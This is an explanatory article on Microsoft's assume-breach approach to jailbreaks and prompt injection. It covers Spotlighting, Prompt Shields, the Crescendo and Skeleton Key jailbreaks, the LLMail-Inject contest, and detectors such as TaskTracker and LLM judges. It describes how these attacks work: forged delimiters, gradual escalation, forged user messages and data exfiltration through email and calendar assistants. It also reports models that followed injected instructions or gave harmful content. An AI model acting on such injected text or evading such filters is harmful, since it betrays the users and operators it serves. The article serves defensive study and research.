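# Microsoft's assume-breach approach to jailbreaks and prompt injection

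## Spotlighting and Prompt Shields, the first defences of March 2024

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers turn one into a product, such as an email assistant or a customer-service chatbot, by giving it instructions in ordinary language. Anyone else who can get text to the model can attack the product in the same way, by trying to give it different instructions. Microsoft sells such assistants under the name Copilot and offers models to other developers through its cloud service, Azure. Since 2024 it has advised engineers and customers to expect some attacks on language models to succeed, and to build products so that a successful attack does little harm.

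That advice developed alongside two defences that Microsoft announced on 28 March 2024. Spotlighting changes the text a model reads so that outside material looks different from instructions. Prompt Shields is a separate program that checks text for signs of an attack. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither can guarantee that an attack will fail.

### Instructions and data in one stream

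When a user asks an email assistant for a summary, the application combines the system prompt (the developer's prewritten instructions), the user's request and the email into a single block of text. The model receives this as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), in which nothing reliably separates one source from another. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compare this to a failure to tell code from data. The code is what the developer wrote, and the data is any text that the developer does not control. The email is data, which the model should summarise and not obey, but the model may obey a sentence in it that is phrased as a command.

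Attackers exploit this in two ways. In a jailbreak, also called direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to make the model break its rules. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* traces the word to smartphone owners who "jailbroke" their phones to escape the manufacturer's restrictions. The victims are the company whose rules the user evades and anyone hurt by the resulting text or action.

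In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads for a user. The user is the victim, and the attacker's instructions run with the user's access rights. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) describes an assistant that can read a mailbox but cannot write messages. An attacker sends a long, ordinary-looking email with instructions near the end. When the victim asks for a summary, the assistant finds a password-reset link elsewhere in the mailbox and sends it to the attacker's server, which is enough to take over an account.

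Jailbreaks are better known, but Ho considers indirect attacks the greater risk because they can give outsiders access to private information. They are also harder to recognise. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is harmless when the account holder types it but an attack when the same words appear in somebody else's email. Some injections are even accidental, as when a model carries out directions that a document gives to its human readers.

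### What Microsoft calls it

Assume breach is a general principle of computer security. Microsoft lists it as one of three principles of Zero Trust, its strategy for protecting networks, along with verifying every request explicitly and granting the least access a task needs. An engineer who assumes breach supposes that an attacker has already got into part of the system and asks what the attacker could reach from there. In an office network, for instance, a stolen password should give access to one employee's files but not to the payroll. Limiting what a successful attack can reach or do is called containment.

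In a June 2024 post on jailbreaks, Microsoft recommended a "zero-trust approach", in which developers assume that any generative model could be jailbroken and limit the damage that would follow. The post treats indirect prompt injection as a kind of jailbreak, though most of Microsoft's other material separates the two. The design guidance in Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* includes the heading "Assume indirect prompt injection will happen". Microsoft's March 2026 announcement, *New tools and guidance*, uses the words "assume breach" and applies them to prompt injection, data poisoning and an attacker's movement from one system to the next.

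Prevention is still useful when a system's designers assume breach. Microsoft's design guidance recommends using ten measures together, which security engineers call defence in depth. The first two on the list are Prompt Shields and Spotlighting.

### How Spotlighting works

Spotlighting needs no change to the model. The application transforms the untrusted text, and the system prompt describes the transformation and tells the model not to follow instructions in the transformed text. Hines and colleagues wanted a signal of origin that runs through all of the untrusted text, so that the model can detect it at any point. They describe three forms, shown here with the sentence "The meeting moves to Tuesday."

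| Form | What the application does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a marker before and after the text | `<< The meeting moves to Tuesday. >>` |
| Datamarking | Replaces each space with a marker | `The^meeting^moves^to^Tuesday.` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in base64, a standard code that represents data with 64 characters | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgbW92ZXMgdG8gVHVlc2RheS4=` |

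Delimiting is the easiest method to add, but Hines and colleagues advise against it. Their reasoning assumes breach, since they argue that a defender must suppose the attacker has obtained the entire system prompt. An attacker who knows the closing marker can write it into an email and put instructions after it, so that they appear to be outside the document. The paper includes delimiting mainly for comparison. By July 2025, Microsoft (2025) was describing a version with a randomised marker, which is much harder to forge.

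Hines and colleagues recommend randomness for datamarking too. Before each call to the model, the application draws a new marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* characters. This gives *N*<sup>*k*</sup> possible markers, so an attacker who guesses once is right with probability 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup>. With a set of 30 characters and a marker of five, that is one chance in 24.3 million. A leaked marker is of little use because the application is unlikely to draw it again.

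The calculation covers only forgery. An attacker can also write a command, let the application mark it like the rest of the email, and hope that the model follows it anyway. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens, however long the marker is.

Another weakness of replacing spaces with markers is that an instruction written without spaces receives no markers. Hines and colleagues suggest inserting the markers at random points between tokens, because text without spaces still divides into tokens.

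Encoding needs a suitable code. ROT13, which swaps each letter for the one thirteen places along the alphabet, undoes itself when applied twice, so an attacker could submit text already scrambled and have the application turn it into a readable command. Hines and colleagues prefer base64. They loosely call it a one-way transformation, meaning that the attacker cannot control the encoder's output, although anyone can decode it.

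### The 2024 experiment

To measure the effect, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic documents. Each contained a variation of the same injected instruction, which told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. The team asked three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. They then calculated the share of attacks that succeeded, known as the attack success rate.

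The keyword made scoring easy. An attack counted as successful if the reply was the keyword alone, but not if the reply was a proper summary that also mentioned a strange instruction in the document, because the model had still completed its task. A looser measure that counted any trace of the attack in the reply showed the same trends.

Without a defence, attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded in roughly 50 to 60% of summaries. A warning in the system prompt not to take instructions from the document hardly changed this. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0%. Question answering was harder to protect, with 8.0% of attacks getting past datamarking and 1.8% getting past encoding. Datamarking worked better on the other models. In question answering, 1.0% of attacks on GPT-4 succeeded, and no attacks on text-davinci-003 succeeded in either task.

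Hines and colleagues also tested whether the transformations reduce performance on ordinary tasks, using four standard language benchmarks that cover questions about a passage, yes-or-no questions, the sentiment of film reviews and the meaning of a word in context. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on any of them. Encoding lowered them severely, because the model made decoding mistakes and sometimes invented content. GPT-4 could handle encoded text on most of the tests. The researchers therefore recommend encoding only with the most capable models, after checking its effect on the task, and at least datamarking everywhere else.

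This makes the paper's headline result somewhat less impressive. Microsoft repeated that result, a fall in attack success from above 50% to below 2%, when it later made Spotlighting a product feature. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding got below 2% in both tasks, and the researchers advise against using encoding with that model. A developer who followed their advice could expect 3 to 8% of attacks to succeed. A 3% success rate is workable for an attacker who can send email for free. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, 22 emails would give about even odds of at least one success.

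A bigger limitation is that the attacks were simple and fixed. Nobody studied the defence and improved the attacks when they failed. The payload was also a request for a word rather than for an action such as forwarding a file.

Hines and colleagues saw a similar problem with another technique. Adding a few worked examples of ignored injections to the system prompt cut attack success on GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 5%, but they were wary of the result because such examples can only reflect known attacks, and the test documents drew on the same knowledge. They expected Spotlighting to generalise better because they thought it addressed the structural cause, but their 1,000 documents could not show whether it does. Later tests by adaptive attackers, who know the defences and revise their attacks after each failure, provide much more direct evidence.

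Hines and colleagues also do not claim to know why Spotlighting works, but they offer an analogy from the history of the telephone. Early networks carried voices and control signals, such as the number dialled, over the same line. Engineers gave the control signals their own frequencies so that conversations would not accidentally interfere with the switching equipment. "Phone phreaks" could still interfere deliberately, and they made free long-distance calls by playing the right tones into the line. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach.

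By this analogy, a language model without Spotlighting is worse off than early telephone networks, because its instructions and data share the same "frequencies" as well as the same channel. Spotlighting may do roughly what separate frequencies did for the telephone, though Hines and colleagues concede that the separation is "not perfectly secure against interference". The equivalent of a separate channel would be a model that responds only to instructions that arrive by a protected route, but they saw no straightforward way to build one with the architectures of the time.

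### How Prompt Shields works

Spotlighting still relies on the model under attack to ignore the injected instruction. Prompt Shields adds a second model, a classifier that labels text as an attack or as harmless. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it as new techniques appear. The product began in November 2023 as Jailbreak Risk Detection. The launch on 28 March 2024, which Zarfati announced, added a second shield to detect indirect attacks and put both shields into public preview. According to Microsoft's release notes, Prompt Shields became generally available in August 2024.

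In user prompts, the classifier looks for four patterns that Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation describes: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversation inserted to confuse the model, role-play as a character without restrictions, and the use of codes or ciphers to get around the rules. In documents it looks for the same four and for six more, which concern what the instruction is meant to achieve:

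- falsifying or hiding information
- gaining access to systems
- stealing, changing or deleting data
- making the assistant unusable
- fraud
- spreading malware

Documents need the longer list because jailbreaks are often recognizable by their wording, while an injected instruction, as Zarfati points out, can read like an everyday office request. A request to find important emails and forward them is normal from the user but alarming in an incoming message. The developer therefore has to mark documents in the prompt so that the classifier can distinguish them from the rest of the text.

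This may be why the two shields had different default settings. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the older version of its developer portal, the shield against jailbreaks was on by default and the one against indirect attacks was off. A developer who never opened the settings therefore had no shield against indirect attacks, the kind that exposes private data to outsiders.

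The developer chooses whether an alert stops a request. In the mode Microsoft calls "block", the service filters out the offending input. In "annotate" mode, it returns a report in which "detected" is true and "filtered" is false, and the request goes ahead. It is then up to the application to refuse the request or take some other defensive step. Alerts can also go to Microsoft Defender, the company's security monitoring product, where staff can compare them with other signs of an attack.

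Annotate mode exists partly because classifiers both miss attacks and flag legitimate input. Microsoft advises developers who get false alarms to switch from blocking to annotating, which spares legitimate users but lets real attacks through unless the application acts on the report. In the Prompt Shields documentation, Microsoft also warns that the service may miss attacks and tells developers always to add further layers of validation. Zarfati's launch announcement included no detection or false-alarm rates, so customers in March 2024 had even less evidence for judging Prompt Shields than for judging Spotlighting.

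Microsoft classes Spotlighting and Prompt Shields as probabilistic defences, which lower the chance that an attack succeeds without ruling it out. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model outputs. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but regards the deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection as an unsolved research problem. It therefore requires that its own products not rely on blocking every injection.

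### The two defences in late 2026

Microsoft still offers both. It now markets Prompt Shields as part of a group of products called Foundry Safety. Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building AI applications.

Developers originally had to apply spotlighting by hand. Microsoft announced it as part of Prompt Shields at its Build conference in 2025, and developers can now turn it on in the settings for document attacks. The setting encodes documents in base64; encoding is the form of spotlighting that Hines and colleagues recommended for capable models. More than two years after the paper, Microsoft still labels the feature a preview and leaves it off by default. Microsoft does not charge separately for it, but base64 makes documents longer, which raises the cost of processing them and can push large ones over the size limit. Model replies also occasionally include an unprompted remark that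 the document was in base64.

A more important gap is that Spotlighting does not work for agents, which are products in which a model uses software tools, for example to open files or send messages. *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025), Microsoft's guide to a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, recommended Prompt Shields and listed Spotlighting among its benefits. Late in 2025 Microsoft (2025) extended its filters, by then renamed guardrails, from models to agents. Prompt Shields works for agents and can scan what a tool sends back, although that function is itself in preview. Microsoft lists Spotlighting as available only for models, and including it in an agent's guardrail has no effect. Developers who want it for an agent, such as one that reads strangers' emails and can also send messages, must build it themselves.

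## Crescendo, Skeleton Key and the case that the weakness is inherent, April 2024 to January 2025

On 2 April 2024, five days after Microsoft announced Prompt Shields, its researchers published a jailbreak that is hard to catch with input filters. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, was one of the two people who discovered it, and by the end of June he had disclosed a second. Both jailbreaks worked on models from most of the leading developers. Russinovich concluded that the weakness comes from how language models work, so developers can reduce it but not remove it. If he is right, designers will always have to assume breach, not just until someone builds a better kind of model.

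### The two disclosures

Russinovich began jailbreaking models in early 2023, when Microsoft had about two months to prepare its Bing Chat assistant for release. The company wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, an earlier chatbot that Twitter users had quickly provoked into racist posts. Its AI red team, which attacks Microsoft's products to find their weaknesses, was looking for extra people to test GPT-4. Russinovich recalled in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024) that the testers found new jailbreaks every few days while the Bing team and OpenAI worked to block them.

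In Crescendo, the first of his disclosures, the attacker begins with harmless questions and gradually leads the model towards material it would normally refuse to provide. According to SC Media's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method*, an attack usually took fewer than ten exchanges. An automated version, in which another model wrote and refined the messages, always got GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 to produce election misinformation and profanity. A filter that reads only the user's messages has little to detect, because the harmful words can all come from the model.

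Skeleton Key persuades a model to relax its safety rules in general, so that it adds a warning to harmful material instead of refusing to produce it. Russinovich discovered it while trying out Llama 3 and at first thought the cause was a gap in Meta's safety training. He then tried it on other companies' models. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven models on which it worked in April and May 2024: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The testers asked about subjects including explosives, biological weapons and self-harm, and all seven models complied fully. Unlike Crescendo, Skeleton Key let them ask directly for what they wanted.

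GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key unless the attacker placed the request in the system prompt. Most products do not let users edit the system prompt, although anyone with direct access to the model can write one. Microsoft took this as a sign that GPT-4's distinction between the system prompt and the user's input made attacks harder. The protection did not extend to GPT-4o, a newer model from the same developer.

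### Filters, monitoring and AI Watchdog

Microsoft reported both techniques privately to the other developers. After Crescendo, it announced AI Watchdog, a separate language model trained on adversarial prompts to check the main model's inputs and outputs. Another new filter examined the pattern of the whole conversation instead of only the latest message.

Microsoft used Prompt Shields to block Skeleton Key in the models it manages on Azure and updated the software behind Copilot. It advised customers to filter inputs and outputs and to write system prompts that forbid attempts to undermine the rules. It also recommended abuse monitoring, in which a separate system looks for recurring signs of misuse.

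Checking outputs is particularly useful against Crescendo because an attacker can keep harmful words out of the questions, but an answer that helps the attacker has to contain the harmful material in some form. Microsoft argues that a monitor avoids the influence of malicious instructions because it is a separate AI system. That claim is too strong if the monitor is itself a language model, since it has to read text that the attacker has shaped. The attacker still has to get past two models with different training, though.

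### Severity depends on the consequence

Microsoft published its zero-trust advice on jailbreaks between the two disclosures, on 4 June 2024. In the same post, Microsoft says that a jailbreak technique has no severity of its own and that an incident should be rated by its consequences. If a chatbot shows harmful text only to the user who asked for it, Microsoft regards the harm as limited. The incident is more serious if other people can see the text or if the jailbreak triggers automated actions. One of the post's examples of possible harm is an attacker dictating the decisions of a system that screens loan or job applications.

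This approach fits Microsoft's description of jailbreaks in the Skeleton Key post as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it will do. Overriding a model's safety rules gives the model no new access, so Skeleton Key does not by itself expose another user's data, and containment can limit the worst outcome.

Russinovich often compares a language model to a very junior employee who is sharp and eager but easily persuaded. A senior colleague might talk such an employee into breaking company policy. Companies therefore do not let junior staff approve million-dollar purchases, and Russinovich would not let a language model approve them either.

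### Why Russinovich thinks the weakness is inherent

In the podcast, Russinovich said of jailbreaks that "it can't be fixed". He attributed them to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and said that prompt injection and hallucination (confident false statements) come from the same source. *The Price of Intelligence*, which he wrote with Ahmed Salem, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and Yonatan Zunger, also argues that these failures are inherent in language models. The magazine ACM Queue published it in January 2025.

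Russinovich emphasised that transformers are autoregressive and probabilistic. An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one of the likelier ones. Safety training makes harmful answers less probable but does not normally reduce their probability to zero. Everything an attacker types becomes part of the text that the next probabilities depend on.

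*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) puts this more formally. Russinovich and Zunger are among the paper's authors, and it draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. It cites theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The team also found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions. This skill makes a model more useful, but the team warns that it may also make the model easier to jailbreak.

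Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that designers must assume a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output and will reveal any private information included in that input. They call it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety, and write that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

The practical aim is to make attacks take more resources than they are worth. Jailbreaking most models took few resources in January 2025, which is why real attackers seldom used sophisticated methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and they note that regulation can also make attacks less worthwhile by requiring better security and punishing offenders. They hope that prompt injection will become a much smaller problem, as the buffer overflow has. A buffer overflow is a programming error that lets an attacker write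 data past the end of its allotted memory and sometimes run it as code. Such errors still occur, but layered defences and safer design have made them much less of a problem than in the early 2000s.

The comparison to buffer overflows is more optimistic than the rest of the argument, because engineers reduced overflows partly with deterministic measures that have no established equivalent for language models. These measures include programming languages that check the size of every write and processors that block code from running in memory reserved for data.

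### Could better models remove it?

Russinovich was speaking of "today's transformer models", so his claim may not apply to a different design. The result about long prompts shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it with reasonable effort or that it will fit within the length a product accepts. It is a good reason not to promise perfect safety, but it cannot show how secure a future model might be in practice.

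Research on how models recognise the source of a text gives more direct evidence. Developers tag each part of a model's input with its source, such as the user, a tool like a web browser, or the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these role tags. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a role from a model's internal activity. The training examples wrapped identical web text in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

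The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. On average, the probes gave text from the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that attributed the whole conversation to the user. The style of the text mattered far more than its tags. In a larger test on four models, the probes still gave text written in the style of a user a 76 to 88% probability of being user text when it was tagged as coming from a tool, which is the mistake that indirect prompt injection relies on.

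The misreading also affects what models do. Ye and colleagues attacked six OpenAI models with text that imitated the models' own reasoning, and about 60% of the attacks succeeded. When they reworded the text to remove the models' style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. This may help explain why datamarking and encoding, which alter the whole document, worked better than delimiters in the Spotlighting tests.

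Ye told MIT Technology Review in July 2026 that there was "a real probability" that the problem was unsolvable (*A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*). The research paper is more cautious, listing as an open question how design and training could give models a clean internal separation between roles. It examined models from 2025, and the probes covered only four of them, so it shows a serious defect in those models but doesn't prove that their successors must share it.

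The experiment suggests how developers might repair the defect. In ordinary conversations, style and tags almost always agree, so a model can do well in training without learning to rely on the tags. Developers could train models on examples in which the two conflict. They could also mark each token's origin in the model's internal representation of it, where an attacker's text cannot forge the mark. Several research groups are working on versions of this second idea. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) predicts that some researcher will eventually separate data from control, as telephone companies once did.

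GPT-4's resistance to Skeleton Key suggests that even partial separation helps. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review that leading models had become much harder to attack with prompt injection, but he doubted that this was enough for highly sensitive uses.

Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still be deceived by false data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is information, not a command, and the assistant needs it to do its job. If the assistant ignores all such statements, it will miss genuine approvals, but if it believes them, an attacker can invent one.

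Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker has made it up. Since the agent has the same evidence in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that falls for 5% of these attacks would have to refuse 95% of the matching genuine requests. Better training can change *p*, but the two error rates always add up to one.

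The proof does not show that such pairs of situations always exist. Whether they exist depends on what the agent can verify, for instance by checking a cryptographic signature, looking up a record or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no set of checks covers every story an attacker could tell, and that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

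Their experiments show how much unverified claims matter in practice. They gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks that did not authorise it to send anything, and had a second model write and revise emails to make it send a message anyway. The attacks succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. An assistant able to check the user's real sent mail could catch many of those forgeries, so the result reflects the lack of verification as much as the model itself.

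Training against injections did not help with this kind of judgement and may have made it worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, this version sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of emails that claimed to have permission for a reply, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary version.

New training methods or architectures may therefore stop models from mistaking a stranger's document for the user's command, but models would still be unable to determine whether an unverifiable statement is true. Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty because the instruction does come from the user, and a poisoner can ask the same question as a toxicologist and give the same reason.

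### When the text itself is the harm

Microsoft's view that harmful text shown to one user does limited damage is reasonable for many jailbreaks. Russinovich usually demonstrates his jailbreaks with questions about petrol bombs, because the information is easy to find elsewhere. The view is much less reasonable for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon, because a single reader is enough to put other people in danger. Skeleton Key worked on requests about biological weapons, among other subjects.

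The usual containment measures, such as restricting the model's permissions or blocking routes for data to leave, do little here because the dangerous material is in the model's ordinary reply to a user entitled to receive replies.

Developers have to rely on other measures. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes those Anthropic adopted in May 2025, when it judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include retraining models to avoid dangerous subjects, filtering questions and answers, and restricting access to the most capable versions. Retraining and filtering are probabilistic. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can attempt a jailbreak but does not stop an approved user from succeeding.

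Several imperfect layers can still be worth having. If an input filter and an output filter each missed one attack in 20, and their mistakes were independent, one attack in 400 would get past both. An attacker would then need about 277 attempts for an even chance of success, which would give abuse monitoring many opportunities to detect the attack. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that gets past one filter may well get past the other. Monitoring also comes too late if the first attempt works, because the attacker keeps the answer even if the account is closed.

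The closest equivalent to containment is to use a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that small models are likely to know only the rudiments of weapons of mass destruction and may not need testing for that risk. Communications of the ACM suggests that a traffic-monitoring system might do better with a narrow vision model that reads licence plates than with a general language model. This approach is harder for a company that sells a general assistant, because its customers want broad knowledge.

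## The LLMail-Inject challenge and other tests by adaptive attackers, December 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 Microsoft opened a public contest, LLMail-Inject, to test how well Spotlighting, Prompt Shields and other defences withstand adaptive attackers. The earlier Spotlighting experiment had left that question open. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. Fewer than 1% of first-phase attempts succeeded, but on one level of the contest, 60% of the teams that attacked Prompt Shields eventually got past it.

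### How the contest worked

The assistant could read a user's emails and act for the user, for instance by sending a message. Entrants played an outsider who could email the user. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes a typical case, in which the user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, the software searches the mailbox, and the model reads the results. The entrant's email had to make the model perform a specific tool call (an action a model takes through software) that the user had not requested. This goal is more realistic than the single keyword in the 2024 Spotlighting experiment.

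The challenge had four levels, which differed in how many emails the model read at once, where the attacker's email appeared among them, whether the search returned that email by default, and whether the attacker also had to get data out of the mailbox. Entrants could attack each level on two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, under five defence settings, which made 40 combinations. GPT-4o-mini had some built-in resistance because OpenAI had trained it to give some sources of instructions priority over others.

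Four of the settings each used one defence: Prompt Shields, Spotlighting, TaskTracker or an LLM judge. The fifth combined them, so an email had to get past all four at once. Entrants knew which defences they faced. Microsoft offered $10,000 in prizes, with bonus points for solving a combination early or one that few others could solve.

### TaskTracker and the LLM judge

TaskTracker looks for an attack's effect on a model instead of examining the attacker's wording. It records the model's activations, the large sets of numbers a model computes as it reads, once after the user's request alone (**a**<sub>1</sub>) and again after the outside text (**a**<sub>2</sub>). An ordinary email should leave the model working on the user's task, while a successful injection shifts it towards a different one. Researchers call this shift task drift.

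A linear probe then examines the difference between the two recordings. It multiplies each number in the difference by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results:

*score* = **w** · (**a**<sub>2</sub> − **a**<sub>1</sub>) + *b*

Here **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. TaskTracker reports an attack if the score is above a chosen threshold. The method needs access to a model's activations, which customers who buy use of a model over the internet do not usually get.

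An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text contains an attack. It needs no special training, and developers can change what it looks for by rewriting the prompt. But as with AI Watchdog, the attacker's text may manipulate the judge too.

### Many failures per attempt, many successes per team

The paper on the contest, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which its authors updated in October 2026, follows the first-phase attempts through each stage of an attack.

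| Stage reached | Attempts (approximate) | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant submitted the email | 371,000 | |
| Search returned it to the model | 362,000 | 98% |
| No detector flagged it | 180,000 | 50% |
| Model used its email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Tool call met the entrant's full goal | 3,000 | 42% |

The detectors stopped about half of the emails that the search returned. The biggest reduction came afterwards, when the model read 180,000 undetected emails and used its email tool in response to only 4% of them. The total includes rough drafts and experiments, so this result does not mean the models could recognise 96% of competent attacks. Disguising an instruction well enough to evade a detector may also make the model less likely to follow it.

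About 0.8% of all attempts succeeded, but success rates were much higher when counted by team. On level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to beat Prompt Shields eventually did, compared with 53% for Spotlighting, 32% for the LLM judge and 17% for all the defences together. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that the top two teams each solved 36 of the 40 combinations and the next two each solved 35. The overall winner was one person working alone.

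Combining the defences clearly helped, but less than it would have if they had failed independently. If success against Prompt Shields, Spotlighting and the judge had been independent, about 10% of teams would have beaten all three (0.60 × 0.53 × 0.32), and fewer still would have beaten those three and TaskTracker with a single email. The actual figure was 17%, probably because teams differed in skill. A team good enough to beat one defence was more likely to beat the others, and stronger teams may also have been more willing to try the hardest setting.

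### What a 0.8% success rate means

A low success rate per attempt gives weak protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.008 and *n* = 500, this comes to 98%. The attacker has even odds of succeeding at least once after 87 attempts. The average first-phase team made well over 1,000 attempts across all the combinations, using either Microsoft's count of 224 teams or the paper's count of 292.

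Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on the 500th try than on the first, but ten small variations on a bad idea will probably all fail for the same reason. Teams also differ in their chance of success. If half the teams had a 1.6% chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average would still be 0.8%, but only about half the teams would have succeeded after 500 attempts, not 98%. This is one reason the real team success rates were so much lower than the formula suggests.

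Entrants in the contest could not read the assistant's replies, and the winner complained that this was unrealistic because "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". A company might notice hundreds of suspicious emails arriving in one employee's mailbox, but an attacker with an account on the same product could make the failed attempts there, see how the assistant responded, and send the victim only the finished email. The victim's employer would then have one message to detect instead of 500.

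### Why a 99.4% detection rate was not enough

In the first phase, Prompt Shields detected 60 to 68% of attacks and the LLM judge detected 99.4%. Prompt Shields therefore missed attacks at more than fifty times the judge's rate, but on level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, the team success rate only fell from 60% with Prompt Shields to 32% with the judge. Teams could keep revising their emails until they found one of the rare versions the judge missed.

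The 99.4% figure also comes from one judge with one prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a judge built on Meta's Llama with four different prompts, using 10,054 texts that mixed indirect injections with harmless material. With one prompt, the judge caught 11% of the injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless texts; with another, it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. Users of an email assistant that wrongly flagged almost one ordinary message in five would soon want to turn the judge off.

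### The second phase

Microsoft started a second phase on 13 March 2025, with two of the original levels and stronger defences. It installed the latest version of Prompt Shields, rewrote the judge's prompt and moved TaskTracker to newer models. It cleaned up incoming text and reworded the system prompt and the user's request to discourage the model from following instructions in emails. A new blocklist caught the successful attacks from the first phase and paraphrases of them. This time nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini.

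The result is encouraging, but the two phases are not a controlled comparison. Microsoft changed all the defences at once, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. The attackers also changed, and the second phase, which had smaller prizes, drew about 91,000 attempts, roughly a quarter as many as the first, so the defences were tested much less. Even if all 91,000 attempts had been independent and aimed at this one setting, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 1 in 30,000.

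The blocklist works best against people who repeat old ideas, and the second phase was too short to show how long attackers would take to find enough new ones. It is still a sensible measure for a real product, since a company can add each new attack it discovers.

### The same attacks on later models

GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3-medium were small models even in 2024, so the updated paper also reports tests of attacks from the contest on later OpenAI models. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. Entrants had written them for different models, so many did not depend on weaknesses specific to one model.

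The researchers also generated new attacks, which succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time on GPT-5.2. In both experiments, the larger model resisted attacks much better than the smaller one. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 faced different attacks, so the figures do not show a steady improvement from one to the other. By late 2026, OpenAI had released newer models than those tested.

A more basic limitation of replays is that nobody revises the attacks for the new model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection. A collection of attacks that succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5. In a test involving calendar events, one method still succeeded 94.6% of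 the time, though another stopped working altogether. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without these additional tests.

### Google's test of Spotlighting

The same paper contains one of the clearest tests of Spotlighting, because it runs each attack method with and without adaptation. The target was Gemini 2.0 acting as an assistant with calendar access. The user had mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation. An attacker then shared a calendar event containing hidden instructions, and the attack succeeded if the model copied the number into the event, where the attacker could read it. Sending private data to an attacker is called data exfiltration.

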